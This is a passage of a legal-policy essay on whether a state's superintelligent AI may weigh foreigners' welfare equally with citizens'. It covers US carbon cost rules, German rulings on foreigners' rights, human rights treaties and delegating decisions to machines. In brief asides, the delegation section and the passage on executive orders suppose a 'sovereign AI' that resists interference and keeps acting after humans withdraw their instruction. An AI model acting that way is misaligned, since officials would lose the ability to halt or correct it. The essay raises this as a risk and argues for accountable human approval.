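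A German minister who used defence money to order option Y would break the rule that budget funds may go only to their stated purpose. The 2 units that citizens lose would not count as the loss, because they are welfare, not government property. Prosecutors would do better to argue that the state had paid for defence and got none. If the Bundestag had voted the money for equal weighting, prosecutors would have no such case against a minister who ordered Y, but they might have one against a minister who ordered option X.

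## What happened when US agencies counted harm to foreigners?

A government can also help foreigners by making its companies and consumers pay, rather than spending its own money. Starting in 2010, US agencies wrote rules for cars, refrigerators and power plants using an estimate of the harm that American carbon emissions do to the whole world. This is the closest thing to a real trial of officials giving foreigners and citizens equal weight, although their method was less equal than it looked.

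### A price on a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. It includes lost harvests, illness, flood damage and damage to ecosystems. Agencies use it in the cost-benefit analyses they have had to carry out for major regulations since 1993 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). If a ton does $37 of harm and a rule costs industry $50 for every ton it prevents, the carbon savings alone do not justify the rule.

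Agencies used to leave carbon dioxide out of their cost-benefit analyses. Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, traces the change to a lawsuit over fuel economy standards for light trucks. The highway safety agency had put a price on pollutants such as ozone but not on carbon dioxide, because it considered the harm too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning, holding that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". Agencies then set their own figures, ranging from $0 to $68 a ton. In 2009 the highway safety agency published one figure of $2 for harm within the United States and another of $33 for harm worldwide.

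In 2009, the Obama administration brought twelve federal bodies together to agree on a single figure for the harm from a ton of emissions. The group averaged the results of three economic models that estimate how emissions warm the planet and what damage follows, up to the year 2300. Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts shrink future losses to state them in today's money. The group's 2010 report put the harm from a ton at $4.70 using a 5 percent rate and $35.10 using 2.5 percent. It chose a central figure of $21.40, using 3 percent. By 2014, revisions and inflation had raised the central figure to about $37.

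The group also decided to count harm everywhere in the world. It reasoned that every country's emissions affect all the others and that no country can solve the problem alone. This departed from Circular A-4, the White House's general guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report any effects abroad separately, but they usually left those effects out. The group estimated that 7 to 23 percent of the harm would fall within the United States, so a figure for Americans alone would have been $3 to $9 a ton instead of $37.

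### The Clean Power Plan

In June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The agency estimated that in 2030 the rule would cost $7.3 billion, borne mostly by American industry, and produce $30 billion in climate benefits worldwide. Rowell calculates that the benefits within the United States, at 7 to 23 percent of the total, would be only $2 billion to $7 billion. She concludes that the rule would have failed a cost-benefit test if the EPA had counted only climate harm to Americans.

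But burning less coal also reduces soot and smog. EPA's *Clean Power Plan* page put the combined health and climate benefits at $55 billion to $93 billion a year. Subtracting the $30 billion in climate benefits leaves roughly $25 billion to $63 billion in health benefits, which the EPA normally counts only within the United States.

| Benefits counted | Benefits, $ billion | After subtracting the $7.3 billion cost |
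|---|---|---|
| Climate, worldwide | 30 | +22.7 |
| Climate, United States only | 2 to 7 | about −5 to 0 |
| Climate and health, United States only | 27 to 70 | about +20 to +63 |

Americans would therefore have come out well ahead even if benefits to everyone else were ignored. The economist Robert Stavins reached a similar conclusion at the time in *Why the benefits of the EPA's new carbon rule outweigh the costs* (Stavins 2014), whose full title adds "for the U.S." and "just not by as much as you've heard". On its climate benefits alone, the rule resembled option Y from the test case, which leaves the paying state's citizens slightly worse off and does a great deal for everyone else. With the health benefits included, it was more like option Z, which satisfies the citizens' floor. Rowell's figures still show that a carbon rule without such large side benefits could pass or fail solely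 because of whom officials count.

Her other comparison, between two ways of valuing Canadian lives, is harder to explain away. Ozone from American chimneys drifts into Canada and kills people there, and the two countries have had an agreement on cross-border air pollution since 1991. At the time, the EPA valued preventing one death at about $8.7 million. A rule that saved ten people from ozone would have counted as worth $87 million if they lived in Buffalo, New York, and nothing if they lived just across the border. If climate change threatened those same Canadians, each of their lives counted as about $4.7 million in the models behind the social cost of carbon.

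Treating the two pollutants differently is partly justified. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so analysts can't easily say where a particular ton does its damage, but they can often work out who breathes a plume of ozone. Rowell suggests that agencies should separate harms by country where they can and use a worldwide total where they can't. That is a reason to report Canadian ozone deaths separately, but it does not explain why agencies should give them no weight.

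### Whose harm, and whose prices?

Rowell thinks that people who argued about a "global" figure were mixing up two decisions. The first, scope, is whether an agency counts damage only at home or everywhere. The second, economic standing, is whose preferences determine what the damage is worth, and is unrelated to standing to sue. For example, an agency might count a flood in Bangladesh but value it at what Americans would pay to prevent it.

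The working group chose a worldwide scope but did not give every person the same value. Two of its three models based the value of preventing a death on average income in the country or region, because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. Rowell reports that this made an American life worth about $9 million, a Canadian life about half that and an Indian life about $90,000, or one hundredth of the American value. The group considered giving extra weight to losses that fall on poor people, which would have raised its overall figure, but decided that the right weights were too hard to determine.

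An AI system could easily have the same problem. Suppose officials tell it to count everyone in the world and to value outcomes by what people would pay for them. For the same cost, it can save either two Americans or a hundred Indians. At the models' prices, the Americans are worth $18 million in total and the Indians $9 million, so the system saves the Americans. If it weighted every life equally, it would save the Indians. An instruction to count everyone is therefore incomplete without an instruction to measure people's welfare rather than their spending power.

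Economic standing leads to a different kind of disagreement. Rowell describes what Americans would pay to prevent climate damage with a simple formula:

value = harm at home + *f* × harm abroad

Here *f* is the share of foreigners' losses that Americans would be willing to treat as their own. If a ton does $6 of harm in the United States and $31 abroad, the value is $6 when *f* is 0, $21.50 when it is 0.5 and $37 when it is 1. A figure of $37 could therefore mean either that foreigners' own preferences count or that Americans care about foreigners' losses as much as foreigners do, and the working group never said which it meant.

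The factor *f* works like the weight *w* in the test case, where the options tie at 0.15. If Americans valued a foreigner's unit at 0.2 of their own, option Y would score 13, Z 12 and X 10, and an official could defend Y as what Americans wanted. If they valued it at 0.1, X would win with 10, against 8 for Z and 7 for Y. This defence fits well with a duty to serve one's own people, but the official would need evidence of how much Americans care about foreigners, and Rowell found hardly any studies in which researchers had asked them. The foreigners' share would also depend on Americans' generosity, which may not last.

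Foreigners might object to the system's values as well as to how much weight it gives their interests. A mandate that gave foreigners scope but no economic standing would count them equally but judge what is good for them by citizens' values. The system could then dam a river abroad because Americans think the villagers would be better off with electricity, even though the villagers would rather keep their valley. Yudkowsky's scheme avoids this by working from everybody's wishes.

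### Harm is different from help

The social cost of carbon counts harm that Americans cause. A state can accept responsibility for its pollution without accepting that it owes foreigners an equal share of everything it makes. Someone who favours "citizens first with limits" could support a worldwide carbon figure for the same reason they would forbid an AI system to poison a neighbouring country's rivers. The precedent therefore supports counting the damage an AI programme does abroad more strongly than it supports choosing Y over a version of X that harms nobody.

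Supporters of the worldwide figure also said it benefited Americans. *Joint Comments to Army Corps on SCC in EIS*, a submission to the US Army Corps of Engineers, argues that a domestic-only figure leaves out damage abroad that spills back into the United States, Americans' financial interests in other countries, and the benefits Americans receive when other countries cut emissions in return. Most of the world's emissions come from outside the United States, so Americans have much to gain if other governments count harm to Americans. But equal weighting doesn't depend on reciprocity, while an official who counts harm to foreigners to encourage reciprocity has a reason to stop if other countries don't reciprocate.

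### Did the statutes allow it?

Agencies need authority from Congress, which has never passed a statute specifying whose climate harm they should count. The working group addressed this in one sentence of its 2010 report, writing that the relevant statutes were usually ambiguous and generally allowed agencies to count either global harm or only domestic harm. Rowell found no agency rule that went further. She argued that each agency should check its own statute, sometimes provision by provision, before relying on harm abroad.

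One of the two important statutes she examines is the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which came out of the Arab oil embargo and aimed to make the United States less dependent on foreign oil. It requires the Department of Energy to consider "the need for national energy and water conservation" when it sets efficiency standards. The department may also consider any other factors it finds relevant, which could easily have included harm abroad. But in a proposed rule for commercial coolers and freezers, the department said it had found no other relevant factors. It still used the worldwide carbon figure and listed the result under "National Benefits".

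The Clean Air Act is less clear about whether harm to foreigners counts. Its stated purpose is to protect "the Nation's air resources" for the good of the nation's population, but Section 115 deals with American pollution that endangers people abroad. If the EPA finds such a danger, it notifies the governor of the state where the pollution originates, and the state must revise its pollution plan. The provision protects only countries that give the United States essentially the same rights. Section 115 could show that Congress cared about foreigners, and a 1965 Senate report did call for protecting them out of fairness. Rowell thinks it may also show that Congress intended foreign harm to count only under this procedure, which the EPA had never used.

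Section 115 shows how a legislature might attach conditions to a humanity-wide mandate. Foreigners would count if their governments offered Americans similar treatment. In the test case, a reciprocity clause could turn equal weighting into a bargain between states, but it would exclude people whose governments refused.

In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigeration equipment challenged new efficiency standards because the department had compared benefits to the whole world with costs to the United States. The Seventh Circuit upheld the standards. JD Supra reports that the court found the department could consider the social cost of carbon because the 1975 Act required it to consider the need for national energy conservation. The court also accepted the department's answer that saving energy at home has effects around the world, so it was reasonable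 to consider those effects in a national policy.

The first Trump administration went back to counting mainly domestic harm and soon lost a court case over it. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management had limited leaks of methane, another greenhouse gas, from oil and gas wells on public land. It later repealed most of these limits, using an estimate of domestic harm that made their benefits look small. In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district court in California set the repeal aside. It held that the bureau could not simply drop a worldwide estimate with strong scientific support, and that the domestic estimate missed ways that damage abroad affects Americans, including through trade, migration and threats to security.

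*Bernhardt* helps foreigners less than it might seem to. Much of the court's reasoning was about foreseeable losses to Americans, so it is compatible with putting citizens first. Within three months, a federal court in Wyoming struck down most of the 2016 limits, partly because the bureau had failed to consider domestic costs and benefits separately.

In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to count worldwide damage again. Ten states sued, and in February 2022 a federal district court in Louisiana banned the administration from using the working group's new estimates or any similar method that considered effects abroad. Chachko's *International Factors in Domestic Regulation* criticises the ruling, *Louisiana v. Biden*, for hardly analysing why the statutes allowed only national considerations. The Fifth Circuit suspended the ban in March 2022 and overturned it in April 2023. It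 held that the states had no standing to sue because any harm to them depended on rules that agencies had not yet written, so it did not decide whether agencies could lawfully count harm to foreigners.

No foreigner was a party to these cases, although people from Bangladesh and Nepal had challenged Germany's climate law in the country's Constitutional Court. American companies and states argued over how much people in other countries should count.

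### Permission by silence

Chachko argues that an agency may consider any factor relevant to its policy, including effects abroad, unless a statute forbids it. She bases this view on a study of agency practice and court decisions that she did with Jack Goldsmith, the critic of cosmopolitan duty. She also thinks agencies may have more freedom than usual in foreign affairs, because courts tend to defer to the president in that area and to read Congress's grants of power broadly.

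One Supreme Court decision suggests the opposite. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court rejected the EPA's foreign policy reasons for refusing to regulate carbon dioxide from new cars because the Clean Air Act did not mention such reasons. Chachko replies that many scholars regard this part of the decision as an exception, and that later courts have not followed it widely. A better answer may be that the EPA was using foreign policy to avoid a duty Congress had given it, whereas an agency that counts foreign harm is still carrying out its duty.

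Chachko and Rowell would agree that an agency must obey a clear ban, but they differ over how to read a statute written with the nation in mind. Chachko says that nothing in these statutes hints at a ban on considering effects abroad. Section 115 might well be such a hint, since Congress had little reason to add a careful procedure for addressing foreign harm if the EPA could already count it under every other section.

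Both wrote under a rule that favoured the agencies. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave courts two steps for reviewing an agency's reading of the statute it administers. The court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question, and if so, followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to the second step and accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. In a study by Orin Kerr that Rowell cites, agencies won 89 percent of the appeals court cases that reached the second step.

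The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute, though they may give the agency's opinion respectful attention. Chachko's argument loses an important support, because an agency no longer wins just by showing that its worldwide reading of an ambiguous statute is reasonable. She can still argue that the worldwide reading is the best one, and that courts should be slow to forbid considerations that Congress did not forbid. The Court also said that *Loper Bright* did not by itself undo earlier decisions made under *Chevron*, so *Zero Zone* remains a precedent, but it binds only courts in three Midwestern states.

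If a statute directed an agency to develop AI "in the national interest", the agency might read this as permission for equal weighting. Before 2024, it could have argued that a prosperous world is in the nation's interest and hoped that a court would defer. Now a judge would look for the most natural meaning of the words, and an instruction that leaves citizens 2 units worse off would be hard to fit within it. The agency would have a much stronger case if Congress had explicitly left it the choice, for example by telling it to pursue whatever benefits it considers appropriate. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies discretion, within limits that courts enforce.

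Even the word "appropriate" in a statute would not settle whose interests count. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, argue that *Loper Bright* strengthens a rule from earlier cases that agencies must normally weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court said in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good". Option Y does far more good than harm to the world, but more harm than good to citizens. A court applying the rule would have to decide whose harm and good to count without guidance from those cases.

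Officials also cannot rely on special treatment in foreign affairs. Graham and Noe report that in February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs, even though tariffs are a traditional tool of foreign policy. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize executive decisions of vast economic or political importance. The Court had already applied that doctrine to the Clean Power Plan in 2022, ruling against the plan without deciding whether the EPA could count benefits to foreigners. The doctrine would surely also apply to setting the goal of a superintelligence.

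### Guidance that changes with the president

In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies. *Circular A-4* (2023) encouraged agencies to count effects worldwide where relevant. According to Graham and Noe, it let them omit a separate national figure if one was not practical to estimate. It also allowed analysts to give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people, which the working group had declined to do in 2010. On paper, this was a step closer to equal weighting, since a dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. The EPA's own central figure for a ton of carbon dioxide had meanwhile reached $190.

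According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. President Trump repealed it on 31 January 2025 and restored the 2003 version. He had already disbanded the working group and withdrawn its estimates on his first day back in office. In his order, quoted in a Council on Environmental Quality notice (CEQ, 2025), he said that agencies should "prioritize the interests of the American people".

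In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). It told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly required, to look only at domestic effects unless the law demanded more, and to avoid putting a dollar value on emissions in almost every case. Clark had earlier been one of the lawyers for the manufacturers in *Zero Zone*. The court had rejected their argument, but his guidance made the ruling matter much less.

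Clark's memo justified the change partly by citing the many uncertainties in the estimates, including future population, economic growth and technology. These uncertainties are real, and the working group's range of figures reflected them. But leaving out a dollar value can have the same effect as setting it at zero, which the appeals court had objected to in the light trucks case. In an article by Lisa Friedman, the economist Michael Greenstone, who helped bring the measure into policy, complained that "feelings, not facts" would now guide decisions. Under the memo, if an appeals court decides that a statute requires a dollar figure, agencies are to ask the Justice Department about their options for declining to follow that ruling in other cases.

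The 2003 circular and Clark's memo remain the reference points in late 2026, but agencies have fewer climate rules to apply them to. In February the EPA published its repeal of the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was its legal basis for regulating them. In late October the administration announced that it was rescinding 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). Law360 reported in September that the EPA's repeals could prepare the way for abandoning climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it (*EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*). A pending Supreme Court case may be slowing the next big repeal (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*).

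Graham and Noe, who both worked in the White House's regulatory review office when it issued the 2003 circular, expect the question of foreign benefits to return under a future president. They think the likely compromise is to require separate national and worldwide estimates, so that officials can decide openly how much weight to give each. A sensible minimum for an AI programme would be to show the legislature separate figures for citizens and for everyone else before anyone chose Y.

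Between 2003 and 2025 the White House twice switched from counting domestic harm to counting worldwide harm and back, without Congress changing the underlying statutes. Guidance let presidents act quickly, and for several years it gave people abroad real influence on American rules. But each president could undo the guidance with a signature, and the foreigners who had benefited had no right to keep it. Clark's memo, like most documents of its kind, states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

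A humanity-wide mandate in an executive order would be just as easy to withdraw, although a sovereign AI might keep following it anyway. The order could also be hard to challenge in court. In *Louisiana v. Biden* the states lost because guidance alone had not yet harmed them, and they could still challenge a particular rule later. An AI system might act on the president's instruction without any further rule, so by the time anyone had standing to sue, it might be too late for a court to prevent the harm.

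## What can people abroad claim from a state?

American agencies counted harm to foreigners when one president told them to and stopped when the next president told them otherwise. People abroad would be safer if they had their own rights against the state that built the AI system. If those rights included equal weight for their interests, the law would already require officials to choose option Y in the test case. German judges have been unusually willing to recognise foreigners' rights, but they have not recognised anything close to a right to equal weight.

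### Spying on foreigners

A 2016 amendment allowed Germany's Federal Intelligence Service to intercept communications between foreigners in other countries. Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, some of them journalists, challenged the amendment under the Basic Law's guarantees of private telecommunications and a free press. Parliament had assumed that these guarantees did not protect foreigners abroad.

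The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) rejected that assumption. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law binds all German state authority to fundamental rights and sets no territorial limit. The judges concluded that these rights should protect people whenever the German state acts and may put them at risk, "irrespective of where and towards whom it does so". Foreigners hold the rights as individuals, so they can go to court over them. The judges saw no conflict with other countries' sovereignty, because the rights restrict only what Germany itself may do.

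The Court still allowed such surveillance in principle. It gave Parliament until the end of 2021 to pass a law that named the rights it restricted, limited the purposes of the surveillance and created independent overseers. The law might also have to regulate algorithms, so that the overseers could check how the service used them.

Foreigners got less protection than Germans. The service may target an individual foreigner's messages in its bulk surveillance without specific grounds, but for a German it must meet the stricter requirements of an individual warrant. The judges explained that surveillance is likely to have worse consequences for Germans, because German authorities can reach them far more easily. They did not argue that a foreigner's privacy is worth less. Someone who weighs everyone equally could accept this reasoning, since it gives more protection to the people who stand to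 lose more.

But the judgment is about what a state does to people. Suppose a German system found the 10 units for option X by reading foreigners' private messages. The government would need a statute with proper safeguards, and the foreigners could sue if there were no such statute. If the system did nothing to them, these rights would not entitle them to a share of the 10 units.

### Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal

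German lawyers distinguish a right against state interference from a right to state protection against other dangers. Governments have much more freedom in how they fulfill the second right, because there is usually more than one way to protect people.

In 2021 people living in Bangladesh and Nepal invoked Germany's duty to protect, arguing that its weak climate targets endangered their lives, health and property. Other complainants, who lived in Germany, won part of their case because the climate statute did not adequately plan for emission cuts after 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) reports that the court rejected the rest of the complaints, including the claims from abroad.

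In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), the lawyer Jasper Mührel explains why the foreign claims failed. The Court agreed to examine the argument about protection but left open whether Germany owed the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal a duty at all. Any such duty would differ from the one Germany owes its residents. A state can protect its residents from climate change both by cutting emissions and by adapting, for instance with dams and irrigation, but Germany has no authority to build dams in Bangladesh. The complainants also could not use the argument that had succeeded for people in Germany, that delay now would mean drastic restrictions on their freedom later, because future German restrictions would not apply to people living in Bangladesh or Nepal.

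Mührel objects that the Court gave Germany credit for measures that help only people in Germany. Suppose Germany's emissions cause 5 units of harm at home and 20 abroad, and new flood defences prevent 4 of the 5. The government has largely protected its residents, but the harm abroad is still 20. Under equal weighting, officials would compare the cost of ending the emissions with all 21 remaining units, not just the 1 unit left at home. Mührel's objection is a good one, because the fact that sovereignty prevents Germany from building dams abroad does not justify giving it more freedom to emit.

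Article 20a of the Basic Law partly fills this gap by requiring the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The Federal Constitutional Court held in the same case that Germany must therefore aim for climate neutrality and seek international solutions. Germany produces only about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but it may not use other countries' emissions as an excuse. It must also avoid giving other states a reason to undermine cooperation. People in Bangladesh benefit from these duties, but Article 20a gives them no individual right to enforce.

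### The drone case

The US air base at Ramstein, in western Germany, has a satellite relay station that helps American forces steer armed drones elsewhere. The US told the German defence ministry about it in 2010 and 2011, and Germany raised no objection. In August 2012 a US drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of two Yemeni men, who later asked German courts to make the German government act.

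According to the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, an appeal court ruled partly in the men's favour in 2019. It ordered Germany to assure itself that the strikes complied with international law and, if necessary, to press for compliance, but did not order it to stop the use of the base. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this ruling in 2020, and the men took their case to the Constitutional Court.

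They lost there too, in July 2025, but the judges set out a new test. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, describe its two stages. Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, the law of war, in cases that involve other countries. This mandate can become a concrete duty to protect particular people, including foreigners abroad, if two conditions hold:

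- The danger has a sufficient link to German state authority. Germany must have made a specific contribution of some weight to it.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate international rules that protect life. The evidence must give real reason to fear such violations, and a mere possibility is not enough.

The claim failed on the second condition. In applying it, judges must give great weight to the German government's view of international law, as long as that view is tenable. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) welcomes the Court's first recognition that such a duty could exist in a purely foreign case, but complains that the judges missed the chance to give the duty practical force. A government can help decide whether it has a duty by giving a legal opinion about its own ally. This is awkward, though judges often know less than ministers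 do about a distant war.

The test could apply to AI if Germany hosted a data centre from which an ally ran a system that was unlawfully killing civilians. But it covers only grave dangers. A foreign government that ran option X from a German data centre without harming anyone would not break any rule that protects life.

### A man from Gaza

In October 2024 Germany licensed exports of tank gearbox parts to Israel, worth about €4.5 million. A Palestinian man living in Gaza asked a German court to suspend the licences. An Israeli air strike had killed his wife and daughter that February, and another killed his father and three of his brothers in December. The administrative court in Frankfurt held that he had no standing, because German export law does not give everyone in the world a right to enforce human rights in German courts. A higher court agreed.

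The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unzulässige Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Genehmigungen für die Ausfuhr von Rüstungsgütern nach Israel* (2026) left those decisions in place. The judges did not decide whether the Ramstein conditions applied. They reasoned that even within Germany, a duty to protect normally entitles people only to measures that are not plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate, and that the duty may require less for people abroad. A person can demand one particular measure only in very special circumstances. Germany had rules on arms exports, had urged Israel to obey international law, sent humanitarian aid and obtained an Israeli assurance about how it would use the equipment. In the judges' view, the man had not shown that cancelling these two licences was the only measure that would be enough.

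In *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko criticise the decision, drawing on the experience of a human rights organisation that supported the complaint. They argue that the Court treated the existence of export rules as proof that the rules work. They also see a circular barrier, because the man could sue only if he had a right, the right depended on a duty, and the Court would not say whether the duty existed.

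The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because the judges assumed for the sake of argument that there might be a duty and still thought the claimant could not demand this remedy. The stronger objection is that no court examined in detail how officials had applied the export rules to these licences, and the rules protect nobody if officials ignore them.

The decision would make it hard for people abroad to influence a German AI system's goal. Even if they proved that Germany had to protect them from the system, the government could choose how, for example by adding a technical safeguard or promising to limit the system's use, so they could hardly insist on option Z.

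### The American answer

Six weeks after the German surveillance judgment, the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had funded groups that fight HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Court held that the condition violated American groups' freedom of speech. In 2020 it ruled five to three that the government could still impose the condition on their legally separate foreign affiliates.

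Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, and called this long settled. He warned that otherwise foreigners could use the Constitution to restrict American soldiers and intelligence officers in other countries. The German judges had just accepted that foreigners could use Germany's constitution to restrict its intelligence officers abroad.

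Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the case was really about the American groups' speech and that earlier decisions did not support such an absolute rule. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), for example, the Court had let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention because the United States completely controls the base. The majority in 2020 kept an exception for places under such control. An AI system that governed a foreign city on American orders might conceivably bring the city's residents within the exception, but a system that merely affected them would not.

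Ordinary American law offers little more. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. If option X poisoned a river in a neighbouring country, the victims would probably need Congress to pass a law for them or their own government to take up their case. Congress can give foreigners such protection, but the Constitution does not require it to.

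### How far do human rights treaties reach?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds all three countries, protects people within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that a person must meet both conditions, and therefore that the treaty does not apply abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, disagrees. Frau and Brunner cite its 1981 decision in a case against Uruguay, whose agents had abducted a man in Argentina. In 2018 the Committee went further and said that a state must respect the right to life of anyone abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The Committee's opinions carry weight but do not bind states.

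Duties under the European Convention on Human Rights also depend on "jurisdiction", which a court interprets in binding decisions. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade, because bombing a city does not amount to controlling it. But the Court held in *Al-Skeini* (2011) that the Convention applied when British soldiers killed civilians in Basra, where the United Kingdom was responsible for security at the time. In 2023 it also allowed two men living in other countries to complain that British agencies had intercepted their messages, because the agencies had searched the messages in Britain.

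The case closest to the situation of a worldwide AI system is *Duarte Agostinho* (2024). Six young people from Portugal sued Portugal and more than thirty other states over climate change. They argued that each state had jurisdiction over them because its emissions harmed them. The Court found jurisdiction only for Portugal. One of its reasons was that the argument would give states Convention duties to people almost anywhere in the world, which is the outcome that supporters of a humanity-wide mandate want.

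A European government whose system took over policing in a foreign city would therefore probably owe the residents Convention rights, but those rights would not include an equal share of whatever the system produced. A European government probably would not owe Convention rights to people abroad just because its system changed world food prices.

### Must rich states help?

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is more promising for people who want benefits. It covers food, health, housing and education, and it does not limit a state's duties to its own territory or jurisdiction. Each state undertakes to work towards these rights, alone and through international assistance and cooperation, "to the maximum of its available resources". Article 15 also recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Germany and the United Kingdom have ratified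 the treaty, but the United States has only signed it.

Since 1990 the committee that monitors this treaty has maintained that cooperation is an obligation, especially for states able to help others. Several rich states disagree. In UN negotiations in 2005, the United Kingdom, Canada and France, among others, called it an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement. The treaty's text supports a middle position. Refusing all cooperation would be hard to reconcile with the text, but no particular country can claim a specific sum under it.

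Superintelligence would strengthen the case for help, because a duty that depends on available resources grows with them. A government that had just gained 10 units could no longer say it lacked the resources to help. On a demanding reading of the duty, it might have to give up some of option X and spend, say, 2 units on ending hunger abroad. But this argument, like Buchanan's about basic rights, would become much weaker once people abroad had enough food and basic health care.

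### Harm across borders

International law is firmer about cross-border damage. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. A state that poisoned its neighbour's river would face a similar objection.

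The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied this principle to the climate in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held unanimously that states must use all available means to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and must cooperate in good faith. These duties are part of customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, so a state that leaves a climate treaty is still bound by them. States must also regulate private companies. A state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach, and may owe compensation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

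An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is strong evidence of what the law is. By analogy, a government would have to assess its AI system's dangers to other countries and take serious precautions, whether it or a company ran the system. How strict the precautions must be would depend on the risk and on the state's capabilities, which would be extensive if it had a superintelligent system.

The duty requires diligent effort but does not guarantee a result. It covers only significant harm, so small losses abroad do not count as they would under equal weighting. One state pays compensation to another, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both have accepted its authority. The climate treaties oblige developed states to provide money and technology to poorer ones, but they do not set each state's share or require it to value foreigners' welfare as highly as its citizens'.

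### Equal rights and equal weight

Human rights belong to everyone equally, but a state can respect them without counting everyone equally. For example, a tourist's right to a fair trial in France does not entitle her to a French pension. Even rights to equal treatment usually allow a government to treat people differently if it has a good reason, and responsibility for its own residents is often such a reason.

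Rights can even conflict with equal weighting. Suppose the system could build a dam abroad that gave people in the cities 20 units of benefit and left villagers upstream 5 units worse off. Equal weighting would favour the dam because it adds a net 15 units. But if the villagers lost those 5 units because soldiers drove them from their homes without compensation, the project would violate human rights law despite the net gain.

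The law described here therefore best fits "citizens first with limits". It forbids some harms and might require some help for the very poor, but it would usually let a state keep most of the gains for its citizens. A state could also be more generous if its own law allowed it. German officials could cite the general mandate from the Ramstein case to support protecting people abroad from atrocities, but not just to make them more comfortable.

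## May officials hand such decisions to a machine?

Even if a legislature validly orders a state's AI system to weigh everyone's welfare equally, officials still need to know whether a machine may make the decision at all. Constitutions give public power to particular people and bodies. When one of these people or bodies transfers a decision to someone or something else, lawyers call it "delegation".

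### Advice, override and no way back

Whether officials may hand such decisions to a machine depends mostly on who can stop it. In the test case, an advisory system might report that option Y produces the largest total gain and leave a minister to approve or reject it. A more independent system would start work on Y by itself, but an official could halt or reverse it. A sovereign AI that resists interference would carry out Y even if nobody still wanted it to.

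Taking advice from an AI raises the fewest problems, because officials have long relied on experts, but an official must still make the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an AI agent's output in a government department may not count as a decision if no authorised officer adopted it. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from a large interest charge. Most of the judges held that the taxpayer could not rely on the letter, because no official had considered his request and reached a conclusion.

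Legislatures can let machines make decisions as well as advise on them. In the United Kingdom, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer decide benefit claims if an official is responsible for operating it. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to issue fully automated decisions if a legal rule permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Choosing between X, Y and Z is almost entirely a matter of judgment, so the German rule would not cover it.

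In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to administrative law for guidance because legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. One of his examples is the threshold at which a developer must thoroughly evaluate a system's risks. He would let an AI do much of the research, but thinks an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposed threshold. The case for human approval is stronger for a decision about a superintelligence's goal, which matters far more than a testing threshold.

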